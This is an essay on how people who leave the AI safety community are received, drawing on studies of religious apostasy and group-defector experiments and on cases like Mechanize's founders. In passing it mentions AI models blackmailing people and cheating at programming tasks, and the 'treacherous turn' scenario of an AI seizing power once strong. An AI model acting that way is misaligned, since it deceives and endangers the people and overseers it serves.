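In the first phase a newcomer feels she has finally found her people, and accepts many of their conclusions without checking them. She may change career and drift away from her old friends. If she seems promising, established members may tell her she is brilliant, offer her a high salary and invite her into trusted circles. In the second phase she starts asking questions and finds that some people believe things mainly because important members do. One of Toner's friends felt unable to think independently at this point, because so much of their career, social life and motivation depended on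 the answers. In the third phase the person concludes that she has wasted years of work, and that people she admired are misguided or even doing harm. She often fades away without explaining why.

Toner's account starts earlier than Ebaugh's, when a person falls for the movement. Her main claim is that the more of their life a person rebuilds around the movement in this period, the more painful doubt and distancing will be. Toner says she went through the phases relatively quickly and early, and suspects this is partly why she still takes part, from a greater distance. She leaves out a search for alternatives, but her examples show why it matters. Some people in the distancing phase no longer believe in what they are doing but don't trust any other plan either, so they are stuck in a job they can't justify.

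The studies of people leaving religious groups give Toner's main claim some support. Björkmark and colleagues thought that leaving was harder for people who had belonged for longer and been more involved, although they hadn't designed their study to compare members in this way. But this could be because people who throw themselves into a movement take any disappointment hard, whether or not they have rebuilt their lives around it. Toner was also likely to remember the friends who suffered most.

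She is also not describing people who stop worrying about AI, though she thinks the claim that AI is one of the biggest threats to humanity is less well supported than the claim that donations go further in poor countries.

### Three people who left

Three members who announced their departure on the Effective Altruism Forum gave quite different accounts of it. None said they had stopped believing AI could cause a catastrophe.

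*Why I left EA* comes closest to describing someone who abandoned concern about AI risk, though it doesn't mention AI. The author, a former insider, had stopped accepting utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the author's view, the case for working on existential risk depends on expected value, which multiplies how good an outcome would be by how likely it is. On that reasoning, a tiny chance of saving humanity can count for more than helping a thousand people for certain. After rejecting utilitarianism, the author also rejected this argument and much of the rest of effective altruism. The author gave up a reason to prioritize existential risks, which isn't the same as deciding that they are small.

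The author described no lost friendships, but said they knew of nobody else who had changed their mind about effective altruism in this way. They still endorsed veganism and valued giving away a significant amount of money and checking that charities work. These views seem very much like ones left over from their time in effective altruism. The author left because these principles weren't distinctive enough to keep them in the community.

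Another member left for reasons that had little to do with whether AI is dangerous. They had joined effective altruism for its concrete projects and disliked its growing interest in existential risk and the far future, although they could follow the reasoning behind it. They had never been very active on the forum, and their excitement had faded over the years. They planned to keep donating, but no longer under the name of effective altruism, and were still looking for a movement that suited them better. They seem to have lost little besides a sense of belonging.

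The most bitter of the three farewells, from 2025 or 2026, is by someone who still considers alignment failures a very serious risk and thinks America's race with China is reckless. They left because they had come to believe many people in effective altruist and rationalist circles, including some who work on AI safety, were mostly after money and power. The writer quit the group chats and ended many friendships, keeping only a very short list of people they still wanted to talk to. They felt they had wasted years of their life, but they also felt better, and wrote that their shoulders were less tense and their hands had stopped shaking.

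In this last post, the author ended the friendships over other people's conduct and remained concerned about AI risk, so the post is not evidence that the community drops people who change their minds about AI. Detailed accounts of what people lost by giving up that concern seem to be rare. Perhaps few people have lost much, or perhaps those who have would rather not write about it.

### What carries over to AI safety

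People who leave AI safety can lose friends too, but the loss is usually less severe than for people who leave a religion. Both interview studies found that people who joined as adults had a former life to go back to, and nearly everyone in AI safety joined as a student or later. A student who joined at 18 is somewhere between the nurse and the people born into the faith, since she has parents and school friends outside but no earlier career. She is unlikely to lose everyone overnight. More probably, her friends would see less of her once she stopped coming to the same offices and parties, or she would lose patience with them, as happened in the bitter farewell.

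The comparison works better for the loss of a sense of purpose. One of the former Witnesses had judged herself by how many hours she spent preaching door to door, and after leaving she had no way to tell how she was doing. Someone who has spent six years judging her work by how much it lowers the chance of human extinction might have the same trouble in an ordinary job. Writing scheduling software for a hospital is useful, but it could feel insignificant compared with trying to save the world.

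Regret over wasted years appears among the Finnish interviewees, in Toner's account and in the bitter farewell, so it probably isn't unique to religion. People in AI safety chose to join, so they may well blame themselves, as the Finnish adult converts did. But their years in the field usually leave them with skills that other employers want, unlike years of preaching door to door.

People who leave AI safety don't face the shunning by relatives that former Witnesses do. An AI safety researcher's parents usually don't belong to the community, and may be pleased if she takes a better-paid job. Her partner might belong, and changing her mind could strain the relationship, but no rule obliges the partner to stop speaking to her. Some of the worst harm in the Witness interviews followed losing contact with a mother or a child, so those interviews are a poor guide to how badly someone would cope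 with leaving AI safety.

People who stop worrying about AI risk also don't face the fear of punishment that can come with leaving a religion. In *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, teenagers who were losing their faith described being terrified of hell. The closest equivalent in AI safety is the fear of being wrong, particularly for someone who moves to capabilities work and may wonder whether she is helping to cause the disaster she used to warn about. But that fear should shrink as she becomes surer of her new opinion.

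People who conclude that AI probably won't kill everyone may even feel relieved, since they lose the fear along with the belief, and they may start planning for their old age again. One former Witness lost her friends when the elders expelled her, but went on believing in Armageddon, and fearing it, for years. The person who wrote the bitter farewell felt better after leaving the community, despite being as worried about AI as ever.

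## Why groups judge defectors more harshly than outsiders

An engineer who leaves an AI safety non-profit after five years to join a capabilities team may face lasting resentment from some of her old colleagues, though she probably wouldn't have upset anybody in AI safety by joining the same team straight from university. Since the 1980s, social psychologists have run experiments on whether people judge members of their own group more harshly than outsiders who do the same thing. The participants were mostly students and paid online participants with no known connection to AI safety, so the results can only suggest how people in AI safety might react.

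### The black sheep effect

In 1988 José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens asked people in Belgium to rate a likeable, neutral or unlikeable person who was either Belgian or North African. Participants rated the likeable Belgian above the likeable North African, but the unlikeable Belgian below the unlikeable North African. Psychologists call this harshness towards a group's own bad members the black sheep effect. In a follow-up experiment it appeared only for qualities that were part of how the group defined itself. AI safety researchers pride themselves on careful reasoning, so a colleague's sloppy argument about AI risk should bother them more than a stranger's, but they shouldn't judge a colleague more harshly for faults unrelated to the group's identity.

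The effect may also depend on how close-knit the group is. The psychologists Lewis and Sherman found it in a fraternity but not in an introductory psychology class. If that holds generally, a Berkeley group house should judge its defectors more harshly than a scattered set of donors would.

Many of the early experiments were small, and small published experiments tend to exaggerate effects. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, ran six larger ones in France and the United States, with 1,132 participants. In three, Americans read that either American or foreign basketball fans had started a fight at the 2016 Olympics. In another, French students judged a homophobic person who was either 21, like them, or 50. Across all six, participants judged their own group's offenders no more harshly than the other group's. The average difference was 0.01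 standard deviations, and the margin of error allowed for only a very small effect.

Bonetto and colleagues didn't register their plans in advance, and they tested only half of the original effect because they left out well-behaved members. Being the same age as a homophobic person is also a weak group tie. But in the two experiments that measured how strongly Americans identified with their country, strong identification didn't produce the effect either.

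*(N)One of us but all of them!* (Khosrowtaj, Teige-Mocigemba and Yzerbyt, 2024) describes three preregistered experiments in which German participants read short news reports of a rape by a German or an Afghan man. In the first, 437 people blamed the two men about equally. In the other two, with 283 and 703 people, everyone read about both men, and participants blamed the German significantly more only if they had read about the Afghan first. In the larger of these, those who read about the Afghan first gave the German a blame score of 6.18 out of 7 and the Afghan 5.73.

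The black sheep effect is less reliable than textbooks have suggested, and may appear mainly when people are already comparing their group with another. People in AI safety often compare themselves with the companies building more powerful systems, so they may be more prone to it than most.

In all three experiments, participants also blamed German culture less than Afghan culture for the crime. People can apparently condemn one of their own without asking whether the group played a part. If the same happens in AI safety, members will attribute a departure to the person's greed or weak character and spend less time on what she disliked about the community.

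### Quitting and joining a rival

None of those experiments involved anyone leaving a group, but Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues (2014) studied that directly in *How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition*. They call a member who joins a competing group a *defector* and one who just leaves a *deserter*, whereas Bromley used "defector" for someone who leaves by agreement.

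In the first experiment, researchers told 45 students that their taste in paintings made them "spherical" or "squared" viewers, though the labels were random. Each student then watched four people in an online chat room work on a logic puzzle. One of the four announced that he was leaving to work with the other type of viewer, and another said he would stay. Students rated both on traits such as likeability, generosity, loyalty and deviousness. Defectors from the students' own group averaged 3.13 out of 7, against 3.66 for defectors from the other group, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Loyal members of the students' own group averaged 5.38.

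The second experiment, with volunteers in India, added deserters. In the third, Americans named a real group they cared about and its main rival, then imagined that a member had left days before a decisive contest. They chose sports teams, book clubs, political parties, companies and universities. Travaglino and colleagues excluded people who misremembered what the leaver did, which left 75 participants in the second experiment and 73 in the third.

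| Average rating out of 7 | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Own member who stayed | 5.6–5.7 | 5.9–6.1 |
| Own member who quit | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Own member who joined the rival | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Rival's member who quit | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Rival's member who switched to the participant's side | 3.8 | 4.6 |

Participants rated members who joined the rival 2.5 to 2.9 points lower than members who stayed, and members who quit without joining the rival 1.2 to 1.6 points lower. They didn't rate their own quitters significantly differently from the rival's, which suggests that quitters lose the extra warmth members receive but aren't seen as villains. These quitters left in the middle of a puzzle or just before a big match. Someone who gradually stops coming to AI safety parties might lose less than 1.2 points, but the experiments didn't include anyone who left gradually.

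In the first two experiments, participants also rated people who had left the rival to join their side below rivals who had stayed loyal, even though the defectors were now helping the participant's side. Perhaps someone who has changed sides once seems likely to do it again.

The samples were small and came from a single team, but the pattern appeared each time and was clearest in groups people really belonged to. If the pattern holds in AI safety, a researcher who leaves to write hospital software will meet some coolness, but much less than one who leaves to build more powerful models.

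The prediction is weaker for the many jobs in between, because participants imagined groups in open competition, where nobody could belong to both. An AI safety researcher can join a company that trains frontier models, keep working on safety and go to the same parties as before. Whether she counts as a defector depends on whether her friends consider the company a rival, and they may disagree. Travaglino and colleagues left open how people judge someone who joins a group that isn't competing with theirs.

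### Criticism from inside and outside

Members also react differently to criticism depending on who makes it. In one early experiment, Australians read positive or negative comments about Australia by an Australian or a foreigner. They tolerated the Australian's criticism surprisingly well but took the foreigner's badly, a pattern called the intergroup sensitivity effect. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) later reported three experiments on what causes it. The usual explanation is that people assume an insider criticises the group because she wants it to improve.

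Outsiders who know a group well don't seem to get the same tolerance as its members. According to *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004), a University of Queensland press release about Hornsey's work, foreigners who had lived in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there.

The intergroup sensitivity effect has survived retesting better than the black sheep effect. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (2021), Thürmer and McCrea criticized most of the classic studies for having too few participants. They have since confirmed the effect in two large studies, with 1,459 and 828 people. Both were registered reports, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data.

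The reaction appears in behaviour as well as in questionnaire answers. *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, by Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, reports five experiments in which people put arguing with an outside critic ahead of finishing their own work, even when they had an incentive to finish. Readers of long comment threads under hostile articles about AI safety may recognise this. In five further experiments, people paid more to punish an outside critic than an inside one.

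Suppose a researcher at a safety non-profit writes that a famous forecast of catastrophe is badly argued. Her colleagues will probably assume that she wants better forecasts. If she announces a month later that she no longer expects a catastrophe, they may read the same post as an attack, although the argument hasn't changed. Her years at the non-profit may then help her no more than the foreigners' years in Australia helped them. But she may keep some credit for having once belonged, which the foreigners never did. The experiments compared members with outsiders, so they don't show whether former members keep that credit.

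*United we stand* (Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois, 2010) found that the size of the insider's advantage depends on conflict between the groups. Conflict probably makes people close ranks, so even a loyal critic could get a worse hearing when AI companies and AI safety groups are fighting over a law. *Who says we are bad people?* (2010) reports that people can be surprisingly responsive to outsiders, particularly when ignoring the criticism would make them look bad. A former member who publishes in a national newspaper may therefore get more of a response than one who posts on LessWrong, though the response might not be friendlier.

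### Protecting an identity or punishing a breach

Psychologists often explain this harshness in terms of identity. People get some of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so a bad member threatens how they see themselves. Lewis and Sherman describe judging that member harshly as a way to protect the group's image, and with it the judge's own. If AI safety researchers decide that someone who joined a capabilities team was never very serious about safety, they can keep thinking well of everyone who stayed.

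The harshness could also be a sanction that makes sense from the group's point of view. AI safety groups give people training, grants, introductions and early access to unpublished research, so they have good reason to discourage anyone from using these for the opposite purpose. *Group Reactions to Disloyal and Loyal Group Members* (2006), an unpublished paper, argues that disliking and punishing deserters may deter other members from leaving. On this account, former colleagues may be right to be angry, but they would also be right to forgive someone who had taken nothing.

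The experiments on deserters and defectors don't fit either account neatly. Participants in the first two had belonged to their groups for a few minutes and had invested nothing in the defector, yet they rated him lower. They also gave lower ratings to people who defected to their own side, whom they had no reason to deter. Both results count against the idea that the harsher judgment is purely a sanction.

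In experiments by Travaglino and colleagues, how strongly participants identified with their group didn't predict how harshly they judged defectors, although one would expect it to if they were protecting an identity. Participants who disliked the rival group more were harsher, because they saw leaving as a more serious breach of the rules. Travaglino and colleagues concluded that participants worried about strengthening the rival as well as about their own group. They acknowledge that nearly everyone identified strongly, with an average of 6.24 out of 7 in the third experiment, so there may have been too little variation to detect an effect of identification.

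In AI safety, a simpler possibility is that members object to a defector's new job because they think it endangers everyone. If so, they should object just as much when a stranger takes it, and there would be no black sheep effect to explain.

An experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would show AI safety workers descriptions of people who had taken the same job on a capabilities team, and change one detail at a time:

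- If a former safety researcher does no worse than an engineer who never belonged, the objection is to the job.
- If she does worse only when the community paid for her training, and better once she has repaid the grant, the harshness looks like a sanction.
- If the grant makes no difference, but she does worse when she was well known or when newspapers covered her move, it looks more like the protection of an identity.

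The design would need to separate the effect of grants from that of prominence, because people who receive large grants also tend to be prominent. Including a well-known volunteer who never took any money would help. The reception of Mechanize's founders is a real case of the same kind, but people were reacting to their prominence, their new work and their public arguments all at once, so it doesn't show the effect of any one of them.

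A sanction may also fail to deter anyone. Reul (2022), a dissertation on the former East Germany and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, describes a long dispute among scholars over whether authorities who label people as defectors frighten them into conforming or push them towards rivals who approve of what they did. In AI safety, where nobody can fire a critic from the whole field, pushing people towards rivals seems at least as likely. Reul also found that groups in conflict treat everyday behaviour as a sign of exceptional disloyalty. If a doubter's friends treat her as a defector for having lunch with people from an AI company, she may become friends with those people instead.

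### Believing former members

The same suspicion affects whether anyone believes what a former member says about the group. Wilson, a sociologist of sects, distrusted such testimony because he thought apostates need to justify their past. A man who spent ten years in a sect has to explain why, and it is easier to say that the leaders deceived him than that he was foolish. Members have their own reason to dismiss him, since they tend to assume that outside critics mean harm.

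Groups that judge defectors harshly may sometimes be partly right. PsyPost's *Humans versus zombies illuminates how people turn against former teammates* describes two experiments by the psychologist Negin Toosi and her colleagues on people who switched between competing groups. Acting aggressively towards their old side helped them feel closer to the new one. Toosi pointed out that the groups were in direct conflict, where an attack on one side helps the other. If this carries over to public criticism, a safety researcher who has just joined a start-up that mocks AI risk might exaggerate her criticism to fit in. But her wish to fit in doesn't show that the criticism is false.

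A group's opponents make the opposite mistake and trust defectors too readily, because a former member seems to have inside knowledge and confirms what they already believe. They also hear mainly from former members who want to speak. Apostates in Bromley's sense were a small minority in Introvigne's survey of former New Acropolis members, so a journalist who relied on them would get a poor idea of what leaving was like for the rest.

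In the two court cases where researchers checked, former members' testimony held up better than current members'. People who stay also have something to protect, so it makes little sense to distrust only those who leave. But court cases mostly concern particular events, such as who gave an order or where money went. A former member is probably most reliable about things she saw herself that a document could contradict, and less reliable about what her old colleagues secretly think.

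A former AI safety researcher might say that a funder turned her down after she published her doubts. Emails and dates could support this, although they might not show why the funder refused. She might also say that half her colleagues share her doubts but are afraid to admit it, which she is in a poor position to know. If she argues that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, other people can check her reasoning themselves, whether she left because of that reasoning, her salary or a quarrel with her director.

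## How departures from AI safety have been received

On 17 April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch studies how fast AI is improving and publishes benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare models. Besiroglu had been its associate director since it opened. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise ordinary jobs. An agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever worked.

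This is the best-documented departure from AI safety, because the founders, their critics and their former director all argued about it in public. The evidence is mostly forum comments and posts on X, which don't show whether anyone was shunned in private.

Some of the hostility had nothing to do with AI safety. *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (TechCrunch, 2025) reports that people on X mocked the startup's mission and the harm they thought it did to Epoch's reputation. One of Epoch's directors joked that a communications crisis was just what they had wanted for their birthday. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, Fortune, 2025) describes a similar backlash against Besiroglu. Anyone who promised to replace every human worker would probably have faced much of this backlash, so it doesn't count as a cost of leaving AI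 safety.

Epoch shared the announcement and wished the three luck. Some members of the Effective Altruism Forum took that as a tacit endorsement. A post there about the launch drew 52 comments.

### "Sellout and traitor"

Barnett wrote on the same forum that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" on X just because he had cofounded an AI startup. He didn't name the person, but those who replied took it to be Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. They mostly debated the two words as he had quoted them, so the source for the wording is his own report.

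Many of the replies took Barnett's side. One commenter called Elmore's post unreasonable and said it made them think less of her, not of Barnett. Another believed she sincerely felt betrayed but thought it corrosive to make such accusations in public based on a feeling. A third found it hard to condemn her for saying "what a lot of people were feeling". At one point Barnett's comment had a score of −1, and a reader who wasn't at all persuaded by his defence asked others to stop downvoting it so that people would still see it.

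They also disagreed about whether Elmore could speak for anybody else. Some thought it was fair to call her "prominent", since she had organised effective altruists at Harvard and written an influential forum post. Others said that the movement treats pause activists as fringe, and that she had knowingly given up influence within it because she found it too cautious.

One commenter looked up "sellout" and "traitor." A sellout betrays his principles for advantage, but Barnett says Mechanize serves his principles. A traitor is gravely disloyal to a person or cause, but Barnett had never claimed to support slowing AI down. Another reader wondered whether anyone would qualify under such strict definitions. That worry is reasonable, because a community that relies on trust needs a way to say that someone has broken it.

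Critics accused the founders of misusing safety money, damaging trust, speeding up AI and believing the wrong things. These four complaints often appeared in the same paragraph, though each has a different answer.

### Safety money

The critic who pressed this complaint hardest said Barnett had accepted AI safety funding and was now allegedly using the results against the funders' wishes. He first described the funders as people who wanted to slow AI down, but after another critic objected, he changed this to people who wanted to understand trends in AI in order to make it safer. He also admitted he didn't know which results Mechanize was using.

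Barnett denied ever spending money earmarked for slowing AI on speeding it up. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that none of his earlier philanthropic support had gone into it. He also said the founders did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs. As far as he knew, the terms of the grant that had paid his salary at Epoch included nothing about slowing AI.

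One critic thought the word "meaningfully" left a lot of room for interpretation. Barnett replied that people were treating an accusation as credible without evidence and after a clear denial, which he called cult-like. He later conceded that the word had probably "generated more heat than light". In that exchange, his critics offered no evidence that Mechanize had reused anything of Epoch's.

A calmer commenter tried to defend the complaint with the example of a young lawyer who spends several years at an environmental charity, which trains her and introduces her to everybody, and then uses the reputation she gained there to get a lucrative job at a logging company. Many people would think badly of her even if she took no documents. Governments often bar departing officials from certain jobs for a time, partly to avoid the appearance of misconduct. A duty of this sort would expire, so Barnett's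 objection that nobody owes past funders a lifetime of agreement doesn't answer it.

The commenter would probably still have cleared Barnett, and that seems right. The lawyer's charity exists to oppose logging, whereas Epoch's staff measured AI progress and disagreed about how to respond to it. But Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, so donors had some reason to assume it shared their aims.

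In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its costs until September 2025, and its director's views changed during that period. One forum member asked whether an organisation in that position should offer to return unspent donations. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours should then also give refunds, since it had shifted towards AI. Epoch's donors did get the research they paid for, which makes it hard to insist on a refund.

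### Burning the commons

Some critics accused the founders of Mechanize, who came from Epoch, of "burning the commons", meaning that they had used up trust that belonged to everyone in the field. A forecasting organisation needs skeptics on its staff, or its forecasts will lean towards what its funders already think. It also needs outsiders to talk to it frankly. If skeptics use what they learn there to start a company that many of those outsiders consider dangerous, the outsiders will say less next time, and funders will be warier of paying for teams that include skeptics. This hurts the next skeptic who applies for a job, who did nothing to cause it. It also hurts Epoch, because funders who think Mechanize does harm now have less reason to support Epoch.

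An Epoch employee replied that this attitude was likely to produce an intellectual bubble. The employee wrote that people will always use what they learn for whatever they think best, and that the AI safety community would be worse off relying only on forecasts from committed advocates. The main critic accepted that screening has drawbacks. He said he would judge a forecast by its quality, whoever made it, and that deciding whom to fund was a separate matter.

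Another commenter asked what the rule would mean for people who leave OpenAI over safety concerns. They also use what they learned there in ways their old employer dislikes, and the AI safety community tends to applaud them. When asked what the Mechanize founders had misused, the critic answered that the founders were recklessly accelerating AI.

This answer makes the complaint mostly about danger, because it treats using your knowledge against former colleagues' wishes as wrong only when the new project is dangerous. The critics' complaint was much more general than a rule against breaking confidences, which would apply even if the project were safe. If an engineer told an Epoch researcher in confidence where her company's agents kept failing, and he then built a product around those failures, he would have broken a promise, however safe AI turned out to be.

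The three skeptics had also helped the people who now felt betrayed. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, points out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two well-known forecasts of very rapid AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with both. One commenter described the arrangement as a fair trade between people whose values partly overlap, and hoped effective altruists would keep making such trades.

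### Speeding up AI

Mechanize's founders want AI to automate the economy as soon as possible because they expect it to create enormous abundance. Their critics think this would bring dangerous systems closer. One argued that because research is work too, no company could automate all work without also helping others build superhuman AI researchers.

An investor in Mechanize, who disclosed the investment on the forum, said he worried much more about AI companies racing to build "geniuses in a data center" than about more economically useful AI. Others doubted that Mechanize would matter, because startups often announce wild ambitions and usually fail. One commenter found it strange that people were treating Mechanize as having a realistic chance of speeding up AI by more than a negligible amount. Another replied that intentions count, and that one can tell people they are making a mistake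 even if they are unlikely to get far.

This is the only complaint that would apply equally to founders with no ties to effective altruism. It's also the most serious if the critics are right about AI. But it can't explain why the reaction was so strong, because strangers launch AI startups constantly and forum users rarely notice. Mechanize's unusually blunt mission must account for some of the attention, and the founders' past for much of the rest.

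### The wrong belief

Barnett thinks his critics were really objecting to his opinion. He wrote that slowing down AI had become a "sacred" value for much of effective altruism, and that it united members more strongly than their official principles did, even though the case for it rests on uncertain factual assumptions. He still considers himself an effective altruist because he wants to use evidence to do good and to weigh problems by their scale.

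Barnett's opinions were well known. In earlier posts he had doubted the "treacherous turn", the idea that an AI might behave well while it is weak and seize power once it is strong. He thought it more likely that no single AI would ever be strong enough. He also argued that judging an action is usually easier than producing one, so people could train a slightly smarter AI to behave well and then use it to help train the next. A critic replied that in experiments this method had helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. Barnett argued that a long pause in AI development would lead to deaths by delaying medical advances that AI could bring. He called human extinction a tragedy, but thought it would not destroy all future value if AI systems carried on a civilisation of their own.

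Readers argued with Barnett's posts, sometimes sharply. One wrote that a possible reading of his view on extinction resembled Nazism, but added that he didn't think Barnett meant it that way and that the posts were good for the community overall. Another thanked him for keeping an underrated perspective in the debate. The organisers of the EA Survey pointed out that his view was more common than he thought. They had asked whether most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds and other nonbiological entities. Of all respondents, 22.2% agreed and about 47% disagreed, but among those who made AI risk a top priority, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed.

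People knew Barnett's views for years, and he kept his job at an organisation funded by AI safety donors. Any funders who misunderstood his views had not been paying attention. One defender said that Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. Another, who had listened to Barnett and Erdil debate on a podcast, thought that by the last hour the two were close to openly laughing at the traditional arguments for AI risk.

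Barnett's critics answered that he was now acting on his opinion, not just holding it. One compared him to a philosopher who argues that existence is on balance bad, and said a free society should let the philosopher publish but still arrest murderers. A more moderate commenter wanted the community to stay open to challenges to its assumptions but condemn people who are far too sure of an unusual view and act on it in harmful ways. This distinction is sensible, but the majority of the community would decide who is too sure, and Barnett's complaint is that the majority itself is too sure.

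### The founders' essay

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) is a reply to critics who "tell us that our work will destroy the world". Because the AI safety community has no standard text, the paper responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI trained by anything like current methods will acquire alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

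Barnett and colleagues object that the book offers almost no evidence that AIs have alien minds. Its online appendix lists cases of models blackmailing people, cheating at programming tasks and praising Hitler. They say these cases are rare and the faults are all human ones, so they hardly suggest an alien mind. A forum reader replied that the danger doesn't depend on AI being alien, because a single human with overwhelming power would be frightening too.

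They also reject the comparison between training an AI and evolution. They argue that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which hold very little information compared with its brain, while gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, directly adjusts every connection in the network. Yudkowsky and Soares had used the comparison to argue that AI will surprise its makers, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream. A critic of the rejection answered that engineers write only a fairly simple scoring rule and don't choose each adjustment themselves, and that a rule that simple would fit into DNA.

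The last dispute is over whether people will get more than one try at making AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI must be safe before it can defeat humanity, since nobody will be able to correct it afterwards. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. In their account, language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched what went wrong and fixed it. This argument relies on the record as of late 2025 and would weaken if that record got worse.

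They end by comparing the book's method to theology, with its untestable claims about beings nobody has seen. Former members of religious groups often say something similar about the beliefs they left, but these three don't describe losing faith.

Another member reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett had defended himself, and the discussion ran into 2026, a year after the split. One reader, who respected people on both sides, found the founders' essays "very angsty" and saw "bad blood" behind them. They reminded him of meat eaters who attack vegans out of irritation. He also thought some attacks on the founders on LessWrong went too far. Another reader blamed the anger on Yudkowsky's contempt for people who disagree with him. Most of the discussion, though, was about the arguments. Two members who disagreed about the danger tried for months to agree on the terms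 of a bet. The worried one wanted to be paid in advance, because winnings would be no use to him after a catastrophe.

### The director who stayed

Sevilla comes closer than any of the founders to having abandoned concern about AI risk. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its dangers, and had grown more skeptical of the risk as he learned more. He still put the chance that AI would be bad for humanity overall at 15%. He worried little about a violent takeover and more about power concentrating in a few hands or people slowly losing control of their affairs. On balance he wanted faster progress, so that people alive now, including his older relatives, could benefit.

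Asked about waiting, he said he wouldn't accept a 100-year delay to reduce the 15% risk to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider it if the risk fell by a factor of 100. He didn't think anybody was likely to face this choice.

Sevilla had described his concern for his family as selfish, and several commenters accepted that description. One said that people were disappointed in his values, since effective altruists are supposed to count everyone's welfare equally. Others replied that very few effective altruists love a stranger as much as their own mother, and that nobody would have complained if he had mentioned his family while arguing for a pause. A critic on LessWrong read his posts as a plain rejection of concern about existential risk. Several people called this unfair, since many in AI safety regard a gradual loss of human control as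 an existential risk.

One commenter assumed from Sevilla's views that he had left to join Mechanize. He hadn't, and he explained that he had also turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch did more good. The commenter corrected the mistake and apologised.

The exchange was uncomfortable, but friendly enough that Sevilla joked during it. His critics mainly attacked his reasoning and values. He had the same donors as the founders and shared some of their opinions, but he had not started a company.

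### A worried researcher and an angry commentator

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He had written at length about how power-seeking AI systems might cause an existential catastrophe. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview piece about Holly Elmore, quotes her one-word response, "Sellout". In *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, a later interview with Shapira, she stood by it and said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

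David Shapiro changed his beliefs about AI risk but continued to talk about AI online. He had started his YouTube channel because he was worried about AI, and wrote a book on how to give it stable, benevolent values. Writing as daveshap (2025), in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, he says that he ran his own experiments, found it easy to give a model whatever values he liked, and asked people in AI safety for contrary evidence, but they had none that satisfied him. He says that when he told them a worldwide pause was politically impossible, they "ganged up on and bullied" him.

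He gives no names, dates or quotations, so nobody can check this. He is also harsh about his former allies, calling them "Doomers" and their movement "a cultish status game", and attributing their views to fame and a natural human preference for bad news. He admits that he enjoyed the same fame when he was warning about AI. It is unclear from his essay whether he became harsh because people bullied him, or whether people were harsh with him because of how he wrote to them.

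### Belief, job, money or manner

| Person | Belief about AI catastrophe | Work | Recorded reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, before Mechanize | Skeptical | Research at Epoch | Long arguments, some thanks, a few harsh remarks about his views |
| Barnett, after | Skeptical | Company to automate all work | "Sellout and traitor", by his account, but also many defenders |
| Sevilla | Less worried than he was | Stayed as director of Epoch | Criticism of his values and reasoning |
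| Carlsmith | Worried, to judge by his earlier work | Moved to Anthropic | "Sellout", from Elmore |
| Shapiro | Skeptical, formerly worried | Independent commentator | Bullying, by his own account |

Barnett is the most useful case because his opinion of AI risk was much the same before and after April 2025, while his job changed. He was called a traitor when he took the new job. The same critic also called Carlsmith a sellout, though Carlsmith held nearly the opposite opinion. Beliefs alone seem to draw argument, which can be unpleasant, while taking a job that someone sees as helping the other side draws accusations of betrayal. This is consistent with the experiments in which people rated a member who joined a rival group lower than one who simply quit.

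The job can't be the whole explanation, because most people in the community don't call safety researchers at AI companies sellouts. In a LessWrong discussion of these quarrels, one Google DeepMind researcher wrote that he would be shocked if as many as half of the safety staff he had in mind there and at other companies lacked a strong motivation to reduce existential risk. Elmore applies a stricter test, which depends on where people work and hardly at all on their private doubts. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from before these departures, has a section whose heading advises people who care about safety not to work for companies building general AI.

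Two of the harshest words in the table are hers, but she is also a poor guide to what the rest of the community will do. Shapira's list of her public quarrels includes Yudkowsky, MIRI, several people at Anthropic and the funder that Carlsmith left. She fights the most worried people in the field as readily as she fights a skeptic, so she is not policing the field's beliefs on its behalf. In the debate under *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a post that asks for donations to the pause movement, an advocate of activism complains that effective altruists now "want to be part of building AI". A reply points out that they hold many different views.

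People seem to judge a job they disapprove of more harshly when the person who takes it has relied on AI safety funding. Sevilla's organisation had relied on that funding as much as the founders had, yet he met a milder response. But once Barnett had taken the job, his critics could cite the funding to argue that he had wronged particular people, as well as being mistaken about AI. They would have found it harder to call an engineer from an ordinary software firm a traitor for founding the same company, because he would have had nobody to betray.

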